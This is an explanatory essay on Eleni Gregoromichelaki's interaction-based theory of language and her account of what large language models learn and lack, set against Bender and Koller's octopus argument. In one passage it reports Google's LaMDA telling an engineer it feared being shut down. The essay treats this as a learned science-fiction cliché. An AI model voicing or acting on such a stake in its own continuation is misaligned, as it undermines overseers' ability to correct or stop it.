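# Eleni Gregoromichelaki on large language models and language as interaction

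## How does Gregoromichelaki say people use language?

Eleni Gregoromichelaki is a professor of linguistics at the University of Gothenburg who studies how conversation works. According to EUTOPIA's profile of her, she took a master's degree in computational linguistics and a doctorate in linguistics at King's College London, and has recently turned to what large language models (LLMs) mean for theories of language. An LLM is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text, usually with further training on human feedback and on tasks. Her view of LLMs follows from her view of how people use language. She holds that a language is a set of skills for doing things with others, which speakers exercise word by word and adjust as they go. In *Process and Dynamics in AI and Language Use*, Gregoromichelaki and Mills (2025) trace many failures of LLMs to the lack of such live adjustment.

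She has developed the theory since at least 2009 with a fairly stable group of co-authors, including Ruth Kempson, Ronnie Cann, Arash Eshghi, Christine Howes and Gregory Mills, so hardly any of its claims are hers alone.

### Sending a message or doing something together

Gregoromichelaki starts by rejecting what linguists call the code model. In that model, a speaker encodes a thought in words, and communication succeeds if a hearer who shares the code decodes the words and arrives at the same thought. Hesitations, restarts and slips count as noise. Eshghi, Howes and Gregoromichelaki (2022), in *Action coordination and learning in dialogue*, trace the model back to Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver's 1949 theory of communication and argue that much of the later research still assumes it, including theories that add a good deal of inference.

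One objection Eshghi and colleagues raise is that no two people speak exactly the same language, because people differ in experience, upbringing, physiology and community. Since people still manage to communicate, Eshghi and colleagues judge success by coordination rather than by matching thoughts. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs, for example, do different things at the same time, and they succeed if their movements fit together.

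Their main example is a short excerpt from a chemistry tutorial in the British National Corpus, a large collection of written and spoken English. The tutor asks whether the student can think of any catalysts. The student suggests potassium permanganate, but as a question. The tutor's reply is unclear on the recording, and the student says "What". The tutor begins a word, "Pla", then breaks off and says "a duck billed". The student asks, "Pardon?" The tutor repeats the phrase, stopping at the same place, and the student finishes it with "Platypus." The tutor says no, the word sounds like a type of pen (presumably a Platignum, a British make). The student says "Platinum," and the tutor confirms it.

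Few of these turns are complete sentences, but each has a function. By offering the first answer as a question, the student shows the tutor how far the student can get alone. With "What" and "Pardon?", the student lets the tutor know that a cue has failed and that another is needed. Only one English word completes "a duck billed", and in saying it the student pronounces the opening sounds of the answer. The correction keeps those sounds but drops the reference to the animal. Decoded as a message, "a duck billed" is part of an animal's name and has nothing to do with catalysts, but it was useful because of what it enabled the student to do next.

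Eshghi and colleagues also conclude that the goal of the exchange belongs to the practice of teaching and that neither person has an overview of it. The transcript doesn't support that much. The tutor must have had "platinum" in mind by the time "Pla" came out, and much of what follows is the tutor steering the student towards that word. But the tutor apparently had no plan for getting there, and seems to have improvised the route through the platypus in response to the student's failures. The code model does not allow for such improvisation.

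### Affordances and repair

The theory calls what "a duck billed" offered the student an affordance, a term borrowed from the psychologist James Gibson. An affordance is an opportunity for action, and Gregoromichelaki, Kempson and Howes (2020), in *Actionism in syntax and semantics*, insist that it is a relation between what people are able to do and what their surroundings make available. A staircase gives an adult, but not a newborn, an opportunity to climb. Similarly, the tutor's phrase gives someone who knows the animal's name an opportunity to complete it, but offers little to someone who doesn't. Several such opportunities are open at any moment in a conversation. On this account, people are drawn to the most promising next step rather than following an overall plan, and taking that step changes the options for both parties.

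Words can acquire their affordances during a single game. *Completability vs (In)completeness* (Gregoromichelaki, Mills and colleagues, 2020) describes pairs of players who have to guide each other through a maze by typed messages. In the first round, one pair wrote things like "top left corner, the very top". By the eleventh, they were exchanging bare coordinates such as "1,2" without explaining the numbers. A player in another pair introduced "ATG" for "at your goal" and used it in the next message to ask whether the partner was there yet. The players built these conventions by interacting. A defender of the code model might point out that the result was still a code, if a small and private one, but that code cannot be what made the interaction possible.

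Repair covers the ways speakers correct, query or adjust what somebody has just said. Eshghi and colleagues call it "a constant feature of interaction" because every contribution is provisional. A speaker finds out what an utterance has done only from what happens next, which either lets it stand or shifts it. Even "mhm" is part of repair, because someone who says it has passed up the chance to query the last remark, so "mhm" and "pardon?" are alternative uses of the same mechanism. Most research on dialogue instead treats a clarification request as the sign of a misunderstanding, a breakdown that the participants stop to mend. Gregoromichelaki, Eshghi and colleagues (2022), in *Language and Cognition as Distributed Process Interactions*, avoid even the word "misunderstanding", because it suggests a common understanding from which the talk has strayed.

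If "repair" covers every turn that adjusts the one before, and every turn does, then counting repairs is the same as counting turns. The explicit forms, such as "What", "Pardon?" and "not platypus", still need a separate name, at least because researchers can look for them when they test repair in LLMs. The 2020 paper on completability accepts that the separate category is useful for description, but argues against explaining these forms by a special mechanism for when ordinary communication fails.

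### "Did you burn" / "myself?"

If people act on each other's half-finished phrases, a grammar has to define what a half-finished phrase is. The theory's best evidence for this is the split utterance, a sentence that one speaker begins and another continues. The break can fall almost anywhere. In one recorded case, a speaker says "I need a a", and the listener supplies "mattock". *Split Utterances in Dialogue* (Purver, Howes and colleagues, 2009), a corpus study that Gregoromichelaki co-authored, found that almost 20% of utterances stretch over more than one turn or speaker, and that nearly 3% pass from one speaker to another. Splits between speakers are therefore not very common, but they matter to the theory because they are normal English, which a grammar of English ought to cover.

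In the crucial example, someone comes out of a smoky kitchen and says they have burnt the kitchen rather badly. The other person begins "Have you burnt", and the cook breaks in with "Myself? No." In *Language as Mechanisms for Interaction* (2016), Kempson, Cann, Gregoromichelaki and Stergios Chatzikyriakidis analyse a simplified version, in which Mary says "Did you burn" and Bob continues "myself? No."

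They use Dynamic Syntax, a grammar in which each word is an instruction for updating a partly built interpretation. The interpretation is a tree that represents the meaning of the words rather than their order. It contains requirements, written with a question mark, for parts that are still missing, and a pointer marks where building continues.

| Input | Instruction |
| --- | --- |
| (start) | Set up a single node with the requirement ?Ty(t), a demand for a clause-sized meaning. |
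| did | Mark the structure as a question. Add a past event and a placeholder for what happened in it. Open a place for an individual and move the pointer there. |
| you | Put in a stand-in for the addressee. Context replaces it with Bob′, the concept of Bob. |
| burn | Add Burn′, which needs two individuals. Make Bob′ the one who does the burning. Open a second place, ?Ty(e), a demand for an individual, and move the pointer there. |
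| myself | IF the same local structure already contains an individual, and that individual is the current speaker, THEN copy it to the pointer; ELSE abort. |

The speaker changes between "burn" and "myself". Mary has been producing words and Bob has been interpreting them, but in Dynamic Syntax both activities use the same instructions and build the same kind of tree. The only difference is that the speaker has an idea, at least one step ahead, of where the tree should go next. So at the break Mary and Bob have matching trees with the pointer at the same open place, and either can fill it. When Bob says "myself", he is the speaker and the tree already contains Bob′, so the condition on "myself" is met and a second Bob′ fills the gap. The finished meaning is ((Burn′(Bob′))(Bob′))(S<sub>PAST</sub>), where the first Bob′ is the victim, the second is the culprit and S<sub>PAST</sub> is the past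 event. If Mary had finished the question herself, she would have needed "yourself", and the result would have been the same.

The exchange is faultless, but joining its words into one string gives "Did you burn myself?", which is not English. A grammar whose rules apply to strings of words has trouble accommodating both facts, because its rule for reflexives requires "myself" to refer back to a nearby first-person word, and the only candidate is "you". Kempson and colleagues conclude that grammatical rules apply to changes of context, not to strings. The context includes who is speaking to whom, and a contribution is well formed if it extends the structure built so far in a way that can still be completed.

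Some continuations are still unacceptable under this scheme. If someone says "You usually" and a bystander, who has so far neither spoken nor been addressed, continues with "burn himself?", the result is bad because the form of the pronoun clashes with the roles at that moment. Grammar also constrains fragments that have no earlier words to attach to. In one Greek example, a woman is looking at the space under a mirror when someone brings her a chair, and she asks in disbelief, "Mum's chair?" She has to put "chair" in the accusative, the case for the thing acted upon, although nobody has used a verb.

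One critic, Kobele, suggested leaving string-based grammar as it is and adding a probabilistic model of what the first speaker was about to say. Kempson, Cann and colleagues (2017), in *Action-Based Grammar*, answered that this could work for helpful completions like "mattock", but that for "myself" the added model would have to overrule the grammar. They call such an account possible but "very unnatural". This argument from economy doesn't refute string-based grammar. A defender of string-based grammar could also label every word with its speaker and check "myself" against the label. That would handle the example, but it would also put the conversational situation into the grammar, which is most of what Gregoromichelaki and her co-authors are asking for.

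Their description of such handovers as "seamless" needs some qualification. Howes, Healey and Mills (2009), in *A: An Experimental Investigation into ... B: ... Split Utterances*, inserted artificial changes of speaker into conversations between people working on a task, and these reliably affected how long people took to respond and how much they edited their next turns. A grammar can permit a change of speaker at any word even if the change affects the participants.

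### Do hearers have to work out intentions?

The most serious rival to this view builds on the work of the philosopher Paul Grice, for whom to mean something is to intend an effect on a hearer partly by getting the hearer to recognise that intention. Hearers treat the words as evidence and infer what the speaker meant. The approach accounts well for remarks that leave most of their content unsaid. In 2010, Massimo Poesio and Hannes Rieser worked out in detail how it can also explain split utterances. On their account, the listener infers from shared knowledge what the speaker is trying to say, adopts the joint plan, and supplies the next piece. That would explain why "mattock" was the right word. A related but more recent approach, the Rational Speech Acts model, expresses this reasoning in probabilities, with speakers and hearers each calculating what the other is likely to mean or understand.

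Against this, Gregoromichelaki and her co-authors point to exchanges in which people seem to respond before there is any intention to recognise. A patient says "the doctor", the listener asks "Chorlton?", and the patient confirms the name before saying what the doctor did. When the listener asks, the patient has not yet expressed a complete thought, which Gricean accounts standardly require. Speakers often start without a complete thought in mind, too. The second speaker also doesn't have to be cooperative. A mother tells her son that he will do his homework, then wash the dishes, "and then", and he finishes her sentence with "you'll give me 10 pounds?" Very young children can complete sentences too. A nursery carer says "And your name is" and the child says "Mary". Kempson and colleagues argue that the unfilled place in the sentence's structure is enough to prompt the child, who does not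 need to reason about what the carer believes or wants.

The nursery example is stronger evidence than the boy's joke, since elaborate reasoning about other minds would be demanding for a toddler. The joke depends on the boy seeing exactly where his mother's list was heading, so a Gricean can say that he recognised her intention before he subverted it.

Eshghi and colleagues add that the calculations are too demanding to keep up with conversation, and cite simulations by Van Arkel and colleagues (2020) in which artificial agents that could repair their exchanges no longer needed to model each other's reasoning. This argument counts against the Rational Speech Acts model if the model describes steps that people go through, but much less so if it describes only the outcome that some less demanding process approximates.

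Kempson and colleagues take a moderate position in their 2017 reply, accepting that mind-reading may be sufficient for communication and denying only that it is necessary. Eshghi and colleagues call it a higher-order skill that people can draw on when they want to. *Incrementality and intention-recognition in utterance processing* (Gregoromichelaki, Kempson and colleagues, 2011) described the use of full intention reasoning in everyday conversation as an open question. Examples of split utterances, however well chosen, cannot show how often adults use it.

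## What do language models learn from text, in her account, and what do they lack?

Gregoromichelaki's published view of neural language systems changed a good deal between 2022 and 2025, though her list of what they lack changed much less. In their 2022 chapter, Eshghi and colleagues wrote that progress in conversational AI seemed to have stagnated and that even more data would not help. In 2025, Gregoromichelaki and Mills explained the systems' success, which they described as "contrary to anybody's expectations until now".

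### The 2022 forecast

The chapter was mainly about end-to-end dialogue systems, which are networks trained on large collections of conversations to produce the next response from the dialogue so far, without separate modules for grammar or meaning. Eshghi and colleagues granted that the output was fluent but complained that it was often generic, depended on only the last turn or two, and strayed from the purpose of the conversation. Most of the studies they cited for these faults date from 2015 to 2020, and they cited a 2017 paper for the claim about data. They extended that claim to Transformers, the network design behind today's LLMs.

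Eshghi and colleagues blamed a narrow range of data with little beyond text, the systems' inability to act on their data and get feedback, and the lack of a body. They traced all this to the code model, which in their view leads engineers to build passive agents that stay the same while they talk. The link to the code model is weak, because an end-to-end system doesn't begin with a thought and encode it, and they themselves say that deep learning is right to do without explicit representations of what the participants have in mind.

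Their alternative, BABBLE, needed very little data. It starts with a few transcripts of successful dialogues and a Dynamic Syntax grammar combined with Type Theory with Records (DS-TTR), a formal way of describing situations. The system builds utterances word by word, by trial and error. After each word, a simulated user checks whether the utterance can still lead to a point where a user in the transcripts would reply. If it can't, the attempt ends and the system receives a penalty. It receives a reward for reaching the goal of the dialogue quickly. With five training dialogues, or 0.13% of a Facebook test collection called bAbI, a BABBLE system could process 74% of the collection. It could also process 65% of a version with added hesitations, restarts and self-corrections. Eshghi and colleagues credit the grammar and the type theory for how little data BABBLE needs. But each system learned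 only one kind of dialogue, and the simulated user it trained with was built from the same transcripts.

By August 2022, Gregoromichelaki and colleagues were also discussing GPT-3, the image generator DALL-E 2 and the multi-task system Gato. They repeated that dialogue systems had plateaued, and wrote that most researchers now conceded "a point of diminishing returns". In support, they cited a 2020 paper in which Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make an argument about meaning but don't measure progress. Yet they also admitted that AI had succeeded without linguists' grammars, and found it "hard to envisage more damaging evidence" against such abstract formalisms.

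OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In February 2023, Gregoromichelaki and her Gothenburg colleague Asad Sayeed held a public discussion about LLMs. The University of Gothenburg's announcement, *Climbing from a parrot to an octopus* (2023), describes ChatGPT's performance as impressive and its manner as "more dialogical and interactive". ChatGPT was trained on far more text and on people's ratings of its answers. Eshghi and colleagues had expected little from more text but had asked for feedback, so their forecast was wrong, but they were partly right about what was missing. However, the model receives these ratings during training, not during a conversation.

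### Why text was enough to get so far

Gregoromichelaki and Mills explain the success by a difference in speed. Talk is fast, since people adjust to each other from one word to the next and most of what they do leaves no trace. The words and patterns they use change more slowly. Following the psychologist Joanna Rączaszek-Leonardi, they treat these slow forms as constraints that channel the fast activity. "How much is this?", for instance, is an old, stable form that narrows down what a shopkeeper can sensibly do in the next few seconds.

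Writing lasts longer than speech and reaches more people, so it can organise larger stretches of language, such as a plot, a genre or a style. A huge body of text is therefore a record of how pieces of language constrain what comes after them. Training on this record adjusts an LLM's network to give a high probability to each word (or part of a word) that actually comes next. It does this by minimising the average of −log P(w<sub>t</sub> | w<sub>1</sub>, …, w<sub>t−1</sub>), where w<sub>t</sub> is the next word and the rest is the text before it. A mechanism called attention weighs all the earlier words in the network's context window for each prediction, so a name on one page can affect a pronoun several pages later. In this way, according to Gregoromichelaki and Mills, LLMs capture "affordances for continuation of the current text".

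The term fits the theory quite well, since the text provides the opportunity and the trained network has the ability to use it. In the August 2022 paper, Gregoromichelaki and colleagues had already compared the chemistry tutorial to prompting a large model. In both, one party sets the goal and judges the responses, and the other has very little agency.

Gregoromichelaki and Mills also count the models' success as support for ecological psychology, which grew out of Gibson's work. On that view, human surroundings are full of patterns that a suitable learner can use, and from texts it can gain "at least a partial grasp" of how a community conceives of the world. The learner needs vast amounts of data and computing power for this.

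This explanation came after the fact, and in 2022 much the same theory had led Gregoromichelaki and her co-authors to expect stagnation. "Affordance for continuation" could also be a new name for a high probability. The contrast between fast and slow does add something, because it implies that models should be best at what writing preserves, such as genre and style, and worst at what people do within seconds and writers leave out. Gregoromichelaki and Mills do not state this prediction.

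### What is still missing

The deficits that Gregoromichelaki and her co-authors name overlap heavily from one text to the next.

| Missing, in their view | Eshghi and colleagues, 2022 | Gregoromichelaki and colleagues, August 2022 | Gregoromichelaki and Mills, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data beyond text | Yes | Yes | No longer: newer systems also learn from images, audio and video |
| Interaction and feedback | Yes | Yes | Yes during use, although training includes human feedback |
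| A body | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learning during use | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from temporary adaptation |
| Values | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |

Of the things LLMs lack, learning during use matters most to the theory. Gregoromichelaki and Mills cite the cognitive scientist Randall Beer, who holds that in people behaviour cannot be separated from learning. The two are separate in an LLM, because training sets the network's internal weights and later conversations don't change them. The model can still adapt to the text in its context window, the limited stretch of text it can consider at once.

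Gregoromichelaki and Mills mention this adaptation only in a parenthesis, but it can be substantial. According to *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (2025), GPT-4o gradually adjusted its sentence structure to its partner's over a conversation, about as much as people do. The experiment covered only English syntax and a single topic. In the theory's own example of learning through interaction, the maze players came to exchange bare coordinates within a single game, which is short enough to fit in a context window. But the window cannot provide lasting change. A tutor who finds that the platypus helps one student can try it on the next, whereas an LLM with fixed weights starts afresh unless other software puts notes from earlier conversations into its context.

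The article's two other criticisms concern how the systems learn. The systems have no realistic setting in which to work out with users what a word should mean and learn from it. They also can't learn by acting on the physical world and registering what happens. Gregoromichelaki and Mills say this results in "multiple failures and unreliability", because users expect human-like interaction.

They give no example of such a failure, and they don't compare lack of interaction with other possible causes. In the same article, they trace both the strengths and the weaknesses of LLMs to memorising regularities and interpolating, or filling in between familiar cases, when a user asks for something new. Bad interpolation is therefore another possible cause, and it could produce a false answer even if the model had a body and a patient conversation partner.

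### Do split utterances count against LLMs?

LLMs learn from strings of words, so the argument from split utterances might seem to apply to them as well as to string-based grammars. When Mary says "Did you burn" and Bob finishes with "myself?", the joined string is not grammatical English.

A transcript, however, is a string that also contains the speakers' names, so "Bob" stands between "burn" and "myself". While Mary is still speaking, a good predictor should give "yourself" a high probability and "myself" a low one. After Bob's name, it should do the reverse. The Dynamic Syntax rule for "myself" depends on who is speaking and who is already part of the structure, and the transcript gives evidence of both. So the example counts against a grammar of bare word strings, but it does not show that a predictor can't learn the pattern.

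In some respects an LLM is closer to Dynamic Syntax than to the grammars that Gregoromichelaki criticises. *Completability vs (In)completeness* argues that well-formed talk requires no notion of a complete sentence, and neither does next-word prediction. For Eshghi and colleagues, grammaticality is a matter of degree and depends on the probability of each step from one word to the next. They give unusual combinations a higher "surprisal" (−log P), the same quantity that LLM training minimises. Gregoromichelaki and colleagues remark that learning a DS-TTR grammar is similar to language modelling. The main difference is that DS-TTR makes its predictions over explicit trees of partial meanings, which LLMs don't have built in.

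A model could learn the pattern, but any particular model may not have. Purver and colleagues found that sentences begun by one speaker and continued by another are uncommon, and those with a reflexive pronoun at the break must be much rarer. Only tests on actual models can show whether they have learned it.

A model that learns only from text has a harder time when the missing piece is not a word. Eshghi and colleagues give the example of someone who says "She played", plays a tune on the piano, says "not", and plays a different tune. The music takes the place of a noun phrase. A written transcript might put "plays tune" in both places and lose the speaker's contrast. The Greek speaker who put "chair" in the accusative was likewise responding to a chair that someone was carrying, not to an earlier word. A system that takes in sound and video could receive the missing information, so these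 examples show a limit of text as input, not of learning by prediction.

Timing is a separate problem. Bob starts speaking before Mary has finished, but an ordinary chat program passes on a message only once the user has sent it. A model behind such a program cannot produce "myself?" at the right moment, however well it has learned the pattern.

### Creativity and the mathematics of 2026

The boldest claim in the 2025 article is that "no substantial creativity and novelty are possible under the current regime". Gregoromichelaki and Mills do not define creativity or offer evidence for the claim, but it fits their description of LLMs as memorising and interpolating. They see no such limit for AI in principle, unlike Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, who argued in 2022 that artificial general intelligence has fundamental limits.

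The journal received the article in June 2024 and the revised version in January 2025, and its examples are GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It is Gregoromichelaki's latest known statement on LLMs. Her University of Gothenburg staff page, *Eleni Gregoromichelaki*, listed no later work on them in June 2026. In May 2025 she and three co-authors published a book on formal semantics, *Types and the Structure of Meaning* (Chatzikyriakidis, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), in which they announce a further volume on dialogue.

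The claim is wrong about what AI can do in late 2026. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen". The proofs show that no procedure with polynomially many additions and multiplications computes the permanent of a matrix, a close relative of the determinant. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to GeekRadar's "OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere" (December 2026). It constructed "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The models could not have memorised these results, because no one had found them before.

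A weaker claim may well be true, that recent models are less inventive than good researchers in open-ended work. In "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI found that recent models doing research tasks reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. But human mathematicians reuse ideas too, and being less inventive does not make a model incapable of novelty.

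A defender could instead emphasize the phrase "the current regime". LLM developers now also train models on tasks with checkable answers and let them use tools. In mathematics, a model can propose a proof, have a program check it, and try again. If the models behind the 2026 results learned in this way, they went beyond predicting text, and their success would support the trial and error with feedback that Eshghi and colleagues recommended in 2022. Gregoromichelaki is not known to have made this reply. If she did, she would have to concede that substantial novelty, at least in mathematics, requires neither a body nor a conversation partner, because a proof checker is neither.

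## Does she think language models understand language?

In their 2025 article, Gregoromichelaki and Mills do not say whether LLMs understand language. They credit the models with "conceptual abilities, however defective", and write that, by interacting with people, the models are becoming able to act in the world through language. They do not claim that LLMs understand as people do or have conscious experience. They attribute the models' failures to the lack of live interaction, a body and learning during use, rather than to a missing link between words and things.

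They reject a well-known argument that LLMs have no grasp of meaning. It starts from a distinction between form, which is words and their arrangement, and what those words mean. LLMs learn from form, the argument goes, so they can't grasp meaning.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding; 2020) gives the standard version of the argument. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate desert islands and telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies with great accuracy. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

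The octopus can keep up the conversation as long as A only wants to chat about the day. Then A invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building one. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often wrote when A talked about ropes and nails. A may well accept this, but only because A supplies the meaning. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus can't give a useful answer. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, an early LLM, nearly the same question, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

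Bender and Koller's story relies on a definition of meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, something a speaker can use e to get across or get done. Understanding e means working out i from it. Intents concern things outside language, so a record that contains only expressions, however large, leaves out the intents. Bender and Koller say the same about conventional meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays constant across contexts. They conclude that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, even in principle.

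The conclusion covers only systems that learn just by predicting text, as GPT-2 did. Bender and Koller allow that a system might learn some meaning if its training also includes photographs, records of successful interaction or tasks that mark how pieces of text are related in meaning. Current chatbots are usually also trained on human ratings, and often on pictures. The argument therefore can't show that they lack understanding, and their sensible advice about bears doesn't refute it.

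### Gothenburg, February 2023

In February 2023, Gregoromichelaki and Sayeed held a public discussion of Bender and Koller's octopus paper. In the University of Gothenburg's announcement, they wrote that they had found its arguments "somewhat lacking to totally unconvincing", though for "rather different reasons". They suspected that they differed because they held different theories of language and the mind, but they did not give their reasons or say which of them was less convinced. Gregoromichelaki probably objected to the distinction between form and meaning, which the announcement calls "presumed" and which she and Mills attacked two years later.

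The announcement overstates the octopus paper's criticism of LLMs. It attributes to Bender and Koller the view that LLMs are bound to fail as useful or even convincing partners in communication. But they call what the models learn "very useful in applications", and the octopus in their thought experiment is quite convincing until it is asked for help with a bear attack.

### Syntax without meaning

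One of Gregoromichelaki and Mills's objections to the octopus argument is that, if it is right, LLMs have mastered English sentence structure without any access to what the sentences mean. That would make the "autonomy of syntax" look like a viable hypothesis. This is the thesis, associated with Noam Chomsky, that the rules of sentence structure form a system of their own, independent of meaning and use. Gregoromichelaki's grammar has no separate level for syntax, so for her this consequence counts against the argument.

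Bender and Koller can accept this consequence. It is unwelcome for one theory of grammar, but that isn't evidence against their argument, which doesn't require syntax to depend on meaning. They themselves report that language models learn subject-verb agreement and something like the grammatical dependencies between words.

It is also doubtful that the consequence extends to people. A machine that learned syntax without meaning would show that such learning is possible, but children could still learn differently. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition, who would gain most from the supposed consequence, insist on this themselves. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), a reply to Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald's defence of language models, argues that LLMs need vast amounts of data and shed no light on how children acquire language.

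### Real concepts or simulated ones?

Gregoromichelaki and Mills direct their next objection as much at the anthropologist Terrence Deacon as at Bender and Koller, because they think Deacon's theory of symbols leads to the same diagnosis. Deacon adapts the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's classification of signs. An icon resembles what it stands for, as a drawing of a tulip does. An index is regularly connected with what it stands for, as the smell of smoke is with fire. A symbol, typically a word, gets its meaning partly from its relations to other words, which is why people can learn the word "unicorn" without seeing one. According to Port's *Terrence Deacon on Human Signs and Symbols* (1999), Deacon holds that indices are built out of icons and symbols out of indices, and that only human brains have symbols.

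Joanna Rączaszek-Leonardi, from whom Gregoromichelaki and Mills take the idea of slow constraints, worked with Deacon on how children come to use symbols. Rączaszek-Leonardi, Nomikou and colleagues (2018), in *Language Development From an Ecological Perspective*, call the process "ungrounding". An infant first meets words as parts of everyday events with a caregiver, alongside gestures and other actions. Gradually the words also become connected to one another, while keeping their ties to events, and these connections help the child talk about things that are absent.

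A text-only LLM never has those ties. As Gregoromichelaki and Mills read him, Deacon would have to say that it learns correlations between pieces of text, which are indices, and uses these to simulate the use of symbols. They find this implausible because LLMs pick up high-level patterns of meaning and apply them appropriately to users' tasks. For example, a model that retells a contract dispute as a fairy tale has to keep track of who owes what to whom while almost all the words change.

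Deacon's own account of LLMs, published a few months later, partly supports their reading. In *Large Language Models as symbolic DNA of cultural dynamics*, Pourdavood, Jacob and Deacon (2025) compare LLMs to DNA. They argue that the models store compressed patterns of human expression, like "fossils", which become meaningful only when people reinterpret them. They say the models contain no understanding of embodied human experience, but they also refuse to call LLMs "mere programmed mimicry", so "simulation" doesn't quite describe their view.

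Bender and Koller have a good reply to the point about performance. In their story, the octopus also makes appropriate small talk, but it is A, the person it is talking to, who does the understanding. They accept that language models capture similarities between words, but call this "only a weak reflection of actual meaning". Gregoromichelaki and Mills offer no test to distinguish a real conceptual ability from a simulated one.

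However, the reply assumes that text is pure form, and a concession by Bender and Koller weakens this assumption. In another of their examples, a model learns from Java programs without seeing what they do when they run. Colleagues pointed out that public Java code contains unit tests, which specify what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller agree that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them. That condition seems unnecessary. If a test specifies that add(2, 3) must equal some number, a model that predicts the next symbol correctly has to produce 5, even if no one has equipped it to recognize tests.

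Ordinary writing contains similar evidence. In it, people answer questions, comply with requests or refuse them, and correct misunderstandings, so text often holds clues to i as well as e. Java is an easy case because a program's inputs and outputs can themselves be written down, unlike a coconut. The clues in ordinary text may be too indirect to settle what "coconut" refers to. But that is a matter of degree, and Bender and Koller's argument was supposed to hold in principle.

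Durt, Froese and Fuchs give a more serious reply to Gregoromichelaki and Mills in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*. Like Gregoromichelaki, they reject the distinction between form and meaning, and they hold that meaning comes from how a community uses language. Text reflects part of that use, so a statistical model of text captures part of meaning. Yet they deny that LLMs understand anything, because the patterns people have left in text are enough to explain the output. They compare language to a glove shaped by speakers' hands, which an LLM moves electronically with no hand inside.

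Durt and colleagues give the example of LaMDA, a Google model that told an engineer it had "a very deep fear of being shut down". A computer that fears being shut down is a science-fiction cliché, like HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so a model that has learned from enough text can express this fear without feeling it. The example works well for feelings but is less persuasive for concepts, since retelling the contract dispute correctly seems to take some grasp of what owing and paying are. But Durt and colleagues show that someone can reject the distinction between form and meaning and still deny that LLMs understand, so Gregoromichelaki needs a further argument to rule out that position.

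### Do pictures need a separate step?

Gregoromichelaki and Mills could also point to multimodal models such as GPT-4o, which handle images and sound as well as text. These models convert everything into one kind of internal representation and generalise from one medium to another. If a learner had to acquire words as empty forms and then link them to things, there should be a separate process for linking them. Gregoromichelaki and Mills see no such process in these models and conclude that none is needed.

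The success of multimodal models is roughly what Bender and Koller would expect. They imagined a model trained on English text and a huge collection of photos, with nothing to connect the two, and argued that it could not answer "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" But they also said that photos added to text could provide the missing grounding, and multimodal models generally learn from pictures paired with words. The objection is stronger against Deacon's theory, in which symbols rest on icons and indices that come first, because a model that learns from words and pictures together need not go through such stages.

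Gregoromichelaki and Mills think people don't need a separate linking step either. Peirce distinguished three parts in the use of a sign: the sign itself, the object it stands for and its effect on an interpreter. The two drop the object and describe what remains as "affordances all the way". On this account, the chemistry student who heard "a duck billed" heard something to complete, rather than registering a string of sounds and then attaching an animal to it. People can also attend to words as forms, but that is a further skill.

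Explaining meaning without referring to objects is harder than this suggests. If someone says a pan is cold and the listener touches it and gets burnt, the remark was wrong because the pan was hot. Gregoromichelaki and Mills, who explain meaning by what people anticipate, can answer that it was wrong because it led the listener to expect a painless touch. But an LLM that works only with text never touches the pan, so it can't discover the mistake that way.

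### Second-hand interaction

The pan raises a difficulty for the whole position. If meaning arises when people act together, it is not obvious how a network could get meaning from stored text. Bender and Koller use evidence about interaction to argue that machines shouldn't be expected to learn meaning from form alone, since children don't. They cite a report that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. They also cite an experiment in which infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from brief sessions with a live speaker, but not from television or radio. Gregoromichelaki's theory fits both results.

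Gregoromichelaki and Mills answer this difficulty by treating text as a record of past interaction, from which a model can "bootstrap conceptual abilities". The maze game suggests how this could work. An outsider who saw only the late messages, such as "1,2", could hardly tell what the numbers were for, but one who read the whole log, beginning with "top left corner, the very top", might work it out without having played.

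The position is consistent if the outsider's knowledge counts as a lesser kind than the players'. An outsider can't ask about a message or try out an abbreviation to see whether the partner accepts it, and neither can a model learning from stored text.

With that proviso, the two sides' views are closer than they seem. Bender and Koller allow that language models learn "some reflection of meaning", and Durt and colleagues say that text reflects part of meaning in a limited and distorted way. Gregoromichelaki and Mills's "partial grasp" is similar to both. The two sides disagree about whether a learner that has got this much from text has concepts of its own or only a record of other people's concepts.

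### Agents by degrees

Gregoromichelaki and Mills also object to treating "Is an AI system an agent?" and "Are its words about anything?" as yes-or-no questions. In their view, anything that takes part in a shared activity gains some power to act. How much power it gains depends on what people use it for, how far they intervene and what the other participants can do. By that standard, the same model has less agency when it corrects someone's spelling than when it negotiates a purchase for them.

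One can reply that A and the octopus keep a conversation going together, but if A does all the interpreting, their joint success is no evidence that the octopus understands. A shopping list is also part of a shared activity and affects what its owner does. Gregoromichelaki and Mills might not mind the comparison, since they find the basis of agency even in "processes of material differentiations". But if everything has some agency, the idea is useful only if we can tell how much each thing has, and they name the relevant factors without saying how to weigh them.

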